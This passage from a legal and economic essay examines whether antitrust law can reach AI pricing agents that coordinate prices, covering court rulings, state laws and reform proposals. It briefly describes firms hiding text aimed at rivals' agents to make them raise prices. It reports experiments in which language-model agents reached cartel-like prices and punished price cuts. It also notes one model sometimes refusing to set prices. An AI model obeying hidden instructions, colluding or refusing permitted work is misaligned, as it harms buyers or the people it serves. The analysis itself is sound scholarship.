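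Michelin won on one point. The Court annulled the inspection decision for the period before January 16, 2019, because the Commission had too little evidence for those years. The Commission therefore cannot use documents from that period, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*. *Michelin declines further EU court fight over tire-cartel raids* (Crofts, 2025) reported in September 2025, while the investigation was still open, that Michelin had decided not to appeal. The ruling establishes only that the Commission had grounds to search. It does not decide whether remarks to investors can amount to a concerted practice without private contact, and documents seized in the raids may make that question irrelevant.

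### Australia's law for banks

Australia tried to regulate signalling directly. From 2012, a law prohibited banks from privately disclosing deposit and loan prices to competitors, with some exceptions. It also prohibited them from disclosing prices or commercial strategy, even publicly, if their purpose was to substantially lessen competition. This second ban could apply to a bank's announcement even if no other bank responded.

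Parliament repealed the law in 2017 and adopted a ban on concerted practices that covers the whole economy. An authority must now show that at least two firms took part, and that their conduct had the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. The ban is less suited than the old law to a signal that no competitor has answered.

### Four questions for an announcement

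Four questions recur in these cases, although no court applies them as a formal checklist. The first is whether the announcement helps buyers, as the pulp producers' price notices did and the oil companies' press releases did not. The second is whether it is specific enough for a rival to act on, as Valassis's plan was. The third is whether it concerns future conduct, and the fourth is whether that conduct depends on what rivals do.

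| Question | An agent posts a price | An agent announces next week's price | A firm publishes its pricing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help buyers? | Yes, they can buy at that price | Yes, if the seller must honor it | Only some rules do |
| Is it specific? | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Does it concern the future? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it depend on rivals? | No | Not openly, but the agent may revise it once rivals respond | Yes, if the rule reacts to their prices |
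| Likely legal position | Lawful, even if rivals match it | Depends on its use to buyers and on what follows | Risky if it promises to follow increases |

A posted price is as specific as a signal can be, but it is legally the safest of the three because a customer can accept it. Agents that matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board, as Anthropic's did, probably would not have broken US or EU law by doing so. That could change if an agent posted prices that no customer was likely to pay. For example, it might raise its price to the monopoly level for one minute at 4 a.m. each night, when rival software would detect the change but few people would be shopping. Although formally a posted price, it would be little more useful to buyers than the oil companies' press releases. The airlines' consent decree banned fares of this kind.

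An announcement of next week's price is harder to classify. It may help shoppers, who can buy on Sunday if they know that a price will rise on Monday. But an increase that the agent can still withdraw is mainly a free test of its rivals' intentions. In the test market, a seller would lose about 73 in profit if it had to charge the monopoly price for seven rounds while its rival stayed at the competitive price, but nothing if it could cancel the increase in time. The most dangerous version would be a series of announcements in which each agent revises its figure until they all match, because this resembles the negotiation that the US government alleged in the airline case.

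A published pricing rule comes closest to what Harrington calls an invitation to collude, though much depends on the rule's content. A firm that announces "We will match any lower price" warns rivals that a cut will win them little, but it also makes customers a familiar promise, which it could defend under *Ethyl* as a legitimate way to attract buyers. That defense would be harder to make for "We will match any increase within an hour," which offers buyers nothing.

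That second rule is valuable to a rival for the same reason AirTran's remark was valuable to Delta: it makes the rival more confident that its move will be matched. A seller in the test market that moves from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns 33.7 a round if its competitor matches at once and 11.8 if it does not, compared with 22.3 if it keeps the competitive price. In a single round, the seller can expect to earn more by moving only if it thinks its competitor is at least 48% likely to match. A credible public rule could raise that estimate to nearly 100%. The FTC could challenge the rule as an invitation to collude without waiting for anyone to accept, but an EU authority would generally need to show that a rival had taken part.

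Firms could also publish such rules where people are unlikely to see them. *Agentic AI*, an April 2026 article by Prompers, Ford and colleagues from the law firm Linklaters, describes competitors hiding text in material they publish regularly, so that their rivals' agents read an instruction to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, is public in the sense that anyone can download it. But it would more clearly fail the test of helping buyers than any press release would, and hiding it would itself be evidence of purpose.

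A firm can leave its pricing rule unpublished so that courts have no announcement to examine. If its agent matches every price increase for a few weeks, a rival's agent can learn the rule from the posted prices, much as Perth's petrol companies learned BP's.

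## Who is liable when pricing agents raise prices together

A plaintiff without an announcement to use as evidence can still examine the software that set the prices. Most US cases about pricing software involve one supplier that advises several competitors, but separate agents reading a public board have no such common supplier. Whether the new rulings and statutes cover these agents depends mainly on whether liability requires the software to use confidential data and whether it requires the sellers to agree to rely on the software.

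### One supplier, many competitors

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Daniel Glad, who leads the Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Glad stressed that the settlement targets only the pooling of competitors' non-public data and does not ban algorithmic pricing. A landlord's agent that reads today's advertised rents has much fresher data than RealPage may now use, but landlords did not give those rents to a shared supplier in confidence.

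Two appeals courts have since ruled on hotel software from another company, Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests sued competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the software at various times from 2004 on. Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, so the judges considered only whether the separate licences restrained competition.

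The judges held that the hotels' licences with Cendyn did not restrain competition, because each hotel could still charge what it liked. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. All the hotels might then charge extra for a late check-out, but each would have as much reason to compete as before. One of Cendyn's tools collected rivals' public prices, and the judges did not treat this as a restraint either.

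Under the opinion, the result might have been different if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential data with another. The judges also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding price decisions to a third party. Because pricing agents set prices without human approval, a plaintiff might argue that a firm using one has done this. But a seller that runs an agent on its own instructions has arguably not handed the decision to anyone else. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objects that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny altogether. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in April 2026.

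Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). These guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their non-public prices and occupancy, knowing that their rivals did the same, and that the program used the pooled data to recommend rates to all of them. They also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more. When a room is empty, a casino hotel loses gambling revenue as well as the room rate, so the judges found it hard to explain without collusion why none of the hotels had cut its rates to fill rooms. The guests still have to prove these allegations.

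Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two courts, which could bring the issue before the Supreme Court. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the different outcomes to the alleged pooling of confidential data. The Las Vegas guests had also dropped the claim that succeeded in Atlantic City, which narrows the conflict.

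Neither ruling offers much help to a buyer who faces separate agents that use only public data. The Third Circuit wrote that AI can let competitors coordinate "without ever communicating with each other", but it still required plus factors in addition to parallel prices. It also repeated that when there are few sellers and they can easily watch each other, their reluctance to cut prices may not indicate an agreement.

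### State laws that also cover public data

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) notes that an early draft would have prohibited algorithms that rely on non-public data. The final definition is not limited to non-public data, and Alston & Bird (2025) read it as covering public data too.

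Two sellers who run the same language model and put each other's posted prices in its prompt might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm. But this is illegal only if it is part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person to adopt a recommended price. The statute makes it easier to start a case, since a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A buyer could get access to sellers' prompts and logs this way, but would still lose without evidence of an agreement or coercion. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that firms using their own proprietary pricing tools are unaffected.

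New York's law on rents goes further. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) calls it the first state law to ban the use of algorithms to set rents. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar data from at least two landlords, analyses the data and recommends a rent. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never contacted another landlord.

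The law has no exception for public data, so it might cover a landlord's own agent that reads two competitors' listings and suggests a rent. But a court could decide that collecting data "from" landlords means the landlords must supply it. An agent that sets the rent itself might not be covered because it recommends nothing, which would be odd for a law meant to preserve landlords' independent judgment.

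A federal judge in Manhattan has since issued a preliminary injunction against the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to show that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, also in Law360, reports that the injunction covers only part of the law and that New York has asked the court to reconsider. If the ruling stands, states may find it harder to restrict software that recommends prices than software that sets them.

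### Collective dominance in the European Union

EU law can hold firms liable even without an agreement. Article 102 of the Treaty forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) confirm that tacit coordination can be enough to make firms collectively dominant. The guidelines apply from October 10, 2026, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

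The Commission lists four factors. The table compares them with what experimenters have found about pricing agents.

| Factor | Evidence from experiments with agents |
|---|---|
| Sellers can reach a common view of the terms | Anthropic's agents matched prices to the penny, but GPT-5.2 often failed to find a profitable price |
| Each seller can see whether the others keep to them | A public board shows every price cut |
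| A credible deterrent exists | GPT-5.2 matched price cuts; most models that Tran and Yu tested did not punish them |
| Competitors and customers cannot break the coordination | A third seller with random low prices broke it in Garra's simulation |

The Commission does not have to prove that anyone threatened or retaliated, because a credible deterrent is enough. Results from a deviation test could therefore be useful evidence even if no seller had ever cut its price in the real market. In a footnote, the Commission adds that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind, although it acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

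But a dominant position is lawful in itself, so an authority must also prove abuse. The guidelines cover conduct that excludes competitors, so they might apply if the agents priced below cost to drive out a newcomer. Buyers who pay too much would need to claim excessive pricing instead. In its 1978 *United Brands* judgment, the Court of Justice called a price excessive if it has no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. The monopoly price in the test market is 31% above the competitive price and 93% above cost, and a court would have to decide whether that is excessive. This route removes the need to find an agreement, but the court must judge the price itself, which Posner wanted to avoid.

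### What prosecutors would ask

Glad also thinks a language model could become the hub of a conspiracy if two competing sellers rely on it and know that one's confidential data could influence what it later recommends to the other. This could happen because many AI providers train their models on customers' inputs by default.

In his view, intent lies with the people who decide to contribute to a system and rely on it. "'The model did it' is not compliance", he told the audience. A company should know what data its pricing tools take in and where the results go. He expects software to make investigations easier because it records every query and more people, such as engineers and data scientists, know how it works. Any of them might report their employer for a reward. The Department paid its first such reward, $1 million, in January 2026.

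His examples all involve confidential data or an agreement. He proposes testing whether a manager "knowingly used a system to do what you could not lawfully do directly". But a manager may lawfully read a rival's posted price and match it, so a manager whose agent only does the same passes the test.

### Turner's objection and the replies to it

In 1962, the Harvard law professor Donald Turner, who later headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, explained why tacit collusion is hard to prohibit. When a market has few sellers, each seller's best price depends on what the others will do. A seller that keeps its price up because rivals would match a cut is acting rationally. Turner argued that a court could not order it to ignore its rivals, because that would be ordering it to act irrationally. Like Posner after him, he feared that judges would end up supervising prices. He preferred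 to break up industries with too few sellers.

Posner answered in his 1969 article that having few sellers makes collusion possible but does not force them to collude. Each seller chooses to keep its price high, and a large enough penalty can change that choice. By 2015, when he wrote the Text Messaging opinion, he found the practical objections more persuasive.

Kaplow still defends the broader view, most fully in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He argues that the law can deter tacit collusion with fines and damages, as it does explicit collusion, without telling sellers what to charge. He also points to a paradox: a law that focuses on communication catches sellers who need to talk but misses markets where coordination is so easy that they don't, even though buyers may be worse off in those markets. Fonseca and Normann's experiment supports the idea that sellers have less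 need to talk where coordination is easier, because chat raised prices least for pairs of sellers.

The disagreement is about whether a penalised seller could have known what to do instead. Members of an explicit cartel can stay away from the meeting, but a seller accused of tacit collusion can only charge less, and it may not know how much less would satisfy a court.

### Whether software changes the answer

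A programmer can delete a rival's price from an agent's prompt, whereas a manager cannot forget it. An inspector can then check the logs to confirm the deletion. Tran and Yu came close to giving the order that Turner thought impossible. They told GPT-5.2 agents that only the current round's profit counted, and the agents stopped punishing price cuts.

Software can therefore be made to obey an order, which answers part of Turner's objection, but the court must still decide what to order. In the test market, a competing seller responds to a rival's 10-cent price cut by lowering its own price nearly 4 cents, so an agent forbidden to react at all would lose profit. To allow the 4-cent response but forbid a 10-cent one, a court would need a good estimate of demand. A vaguer order can have unintended effects. When Keppo and colleagues told agents not to collude, the agents' prices fell almost to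 cost.

The order also applies only to the agent, so a seller could try a different prompt every month, without mentioning rivals, and keep the most profitable one. If its competitors do the same, the prompts they all keep may be ones that together hold prices high. The people choosing the prompts would then be doing the learning that the court had stopped the software from doing.

### Six proposals

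Scholars and lawmakers have several ways to put these ideas into practice. The table shows how each would apply to agents that coordinate only through posted prices.

| Proposal | What someone must prove | Who bears the cost of mistakes | Lawful pricing it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban rules that punish price cuts | The agent responds to a cut more strongly than a competing seller would | Sellers that were only defending their sales | Promises to match any lower price |
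| Limit reactions to rivals' prices | The software used those prices, or changed its own too often | Buyers, if discounts spread more slowly | Undercutting a rival |
| Have marketplaces reward price cuts | Nothing about any seller | Sellers with higher costs, and buyers who prefer their products | Charging more for a better product |
| Certify agents before use | The seller must show that its agent competes in tests | Sellers that wait for approval, and buyers if the tests miss collusion | New software, however competitive |
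| Make the deploying firm liable | The price was above the competitive level because of the agent | Sellers whose agents overcharge by mistake | Price leadership and high markups |
| Make the model's developer liable | The model caused the high price, and the developer could have prevented it | Developers, and customers who lose access to their models | Any use of a general model for pricing |

### Rules about how an agent may react

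Harrington's 2019 article proposes banning pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. The program's behavior would itself be the offence, so an authority would not have to find an agreement. He suggests that researchers first produce collusion in simulated markets, then identify what the colluding programs have in common, and check whether banning those features would also prevent efficient pricing.

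A deviation test could provide the proof, but language models complicate it because nobody programs the punishment into the agent, and the same agent may respond differently on another day. The commercial model that Tran and Yu ran twice under identical conditions repeated its answers less than half the time, so an authority would need many tests before accusing anyone. A shop that promises to match any lower price would also fail every test, while agents that ignore their rivals and charge twice their cost would pass.

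Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein's *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which the Third Circuit cites, argues that fast pricing software can raise prices without collusion. It proposes regulating the software directly, for example by restricting its use of rivals' prices or how often it can change its own. Such rules are the easiest to enforce, since an inspector only needs to see what data the software received and when it changed prices.

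The evidence supports restricting the agents' data more than slowing the software down. Prices fell sharply when Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's price from one of two DeepSeek agents. But patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price even when they take a long time to notice price cuts, and Perth's limit of one petrol price a day did not stop BP from leading increases.

Restricting data could also hurt buyers, because a new seller needs to know the going price to undercut it. If the rule covered only software, a seller could get around it by having an employee read rivals' prices and adjust the agent's instructions every morning.

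### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) considers changing how a marketplace displays products, rather than changing the sellers' software. The marketplace shows sellers that cut prices to more buyers, which makes undercutting more profitable. It needs very little information to do this and doesn't have to accuse anyone.

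The test market shows why a simple version may fail. Suppose the marketplace displays only the cheaper product, or both if their prices are equal. A seller that abandons the monopoly price can then earn about 55 in one round by charging 1.80, compared with 41 from the best price cut under an ordinary display. But the punishment that follows is also harsher, because competition for the single place drives prices down to cost. These two effects almost cancel out, so sellers can still sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of about 0.39, as they can under an ordinary display. If the marketplace instead chose one seller at random whenever prices were equal, buyers would be worse off, because with only one product displayed at 1.925, 43 out of 100 would buy nothing, up from 27.

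Johnson and colleagues' more sophisticated rule takes past prices into account. A seller that has cut its price gets an advantage in keeping its prominent place, so rivals cannot win that place back just by matching the cut. In theory this lowers prices even if sellers are extremely patient, and it worked in simulations with Q-learning programs. Agents that reason about the rule might find a way around it. Sellers on Amazon already compete for the Buy Box partly on price, and some still use resetting software.

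The marketplace also needs an incentive to adopt a rule that lowers prices. If it earns a percentage of sales, the rule may pay for itself by bringing in more buyers, but an authority might have to impose the rule on a marketplace that profits from high prices.

### Certification before use

An authority could instead require sellers to show, before using an agent, that it competes. The authority would then not have to gather evidence after buyers had overpaid.

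It would be hard to choose enough tests. Only two of Tran and Yu's eight GPT-5.2 sessions reached cartel-like prices. If that rate were exact, five test runs would miss the problem 24% of the time and ten runs would miss it 6% of the time. Agents also behave differently with different rivals. There are 495 ways to fill a four-seller market from nine models, so testing each combination ten times would take almost 5,000 runs for a single set of instructions. The results might no longer apply if the seller then changed a sentence in the prompt or the developer updated the model.

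A large retailer could pay for repeated testing more easily than a small one, so certification might leave fewer competitors. A lighter version would require sellers to record which model and instructions they used, and would require testing only for agents in markets with few sellers. The certificate should not protect a seller from later investigation, since an agent that passed a test with one set of rivals may collude with a different set.

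### Liability for the firm that uses the agent

Existing law can handle an explicit agreement between pricing agents. If one seller's agent emails a competitor to propose a price and the competitor's agent accepts, a court can examine that exchange of assurances and only needs to attribute it to the firms. A useful EU precedent is *VM Remonts* (2016), in which the Court of Justice held that a firm can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

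When agents only post prices, a court has no unlawful conduct to attribute to the seller, because a manager could lawfully do the same. Legislators would have to create a new kind of liability, such as liability for any overcharge an agent causes. This could strongly deter collusion. At the monopoly price in the test market, each seller overcharges its customers by about 16.5 per round. US plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, or 49.5, while the seller gains only 11.5 from colluding. A 23% chance of having to pay would be enough to make collusion unprofitable.

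The same rule would penalize mistakes heavily. Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini sellers gained almost nothing from overcharging, but each would owe 46 per round, which is almost twice their entire profit and nearly as much as a successful colluder would owe.

A negligence rule would be fairer, because a firm would pay only if it skipped reasonable tests or kept using an agent after learning that the agent punished price cuts. But people could reasonably disagree about what a firm should have known. Fish and colleagues' profit prompt contained no hint of collusion, and a seller who wrote something similar before their study appeared could hardly have foreseen the result. Firms might also avoid testing, or stop agents from keeping notes, to have less to hand over in court. Legislators could counter this by presuming negligence when a firm has no records.

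### Liability for the model's developer

There are good reasons to give a model's developer some responsibility. The developer can correct a problem once for thousands of sellers, who may all lack the skill to find it. It is also the only party that can notice when many competitors use the same model.

The main difficulty in holding a developer liable is proving that the model, rather than the seller's instructions, raised the price. The same DeepSeek model charged high or competitive prices depending on whether Keppo and colleagues' prompt told it to value future profits, and the developer did not know the prompt or the market. A developer that published its model for anyone to download also cannot correct the copies already in use.

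If developers were liable for every overcharge, they might make their models refuse to set prices at all, as Claude 2.1 sometimes did. That would also stop new sellers from using the models to undercut established ones. New York's law is narrower and makes a supplier liable if it knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement between landlords. A developer that designs a model for pricing and advertises that it avoids price wars has much more control over the outcome, and knows more about it, than one that sells a general-purpose chatbot. Legislators could require developers of general-purpose models to publish the results of deviation tests and warn sellers about instructions that tend to raise prices.

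### The case for leaving unilateral pricing alone

A seller that reads public prices and chooses its own is competing in the way antitrust law is supposed to protect. When one shop offers a discount, its rivals see it and cut their own prices to keep their customers. This ability to react deters price cuts in a cartel, but it spreads them in a competitive market. On Amazon, market prices fell by almost 10% after a seller began using a repricer. The Ninth Circuit similarly warned that stopping firms from using the same services as their competitors could harm competition.

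Authorities would also accuse many innocent sellers. Only one of the nine prompted models that Tran and Yu tested showed strategic punishment. Suppose the same share of 900 real agents, or 100, punish price cuts, and a test flags 90% of those 100 and 10% of the other 800. The authority would then flag 90 agents that punish price cuts and 80 that don't. Judging by prices alone might be worse, because several of the models that did not punish also charged high prices.

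Sellers would change their behavior to avoid these errors. If reacting to a rival is legally risky and a fixed markup is safe, a seller might replace an agent that follows discounts with one that always charges twice its cost. Posner's newcomer, who only charges the going rate, would also have to worry about liability. Large firms can pay lawyers to manage such risks, but small sellers may stop using the software that lets them compete with large firms.

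The benefits are less certain than these drawbacks. The studies that found higher prices in real markets covered older programs, and in experiments collusion often weakens as more sellers join. Some combinations of models compete hard without any intervention, and sellers have a strong incentive to replace agents that lose money by overcharging. Authorities can also block mergers that would leave too few sellers, or help new sellers enter, without judging anyone's prices.

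This case is strongest against damages and criminal penalties, which can ruin a seller that did nothing wrong. It is weaker in a market with two or three sellers that newcomers cannot easily enter, because buyers there cannot wait for competition to correct the price, and they bear the whole cost if no one intervenes. An authority can also intervene without punishing anyone. Britain's authority issued its order against general cement price letters after a market investigation, without having to prove that the suppliers had broken the law. A similar order could require a few sellers to remove rivals' prices from their agents' prompts for a year, and the sellers could put the prices back if the authority turned out to be wrong.
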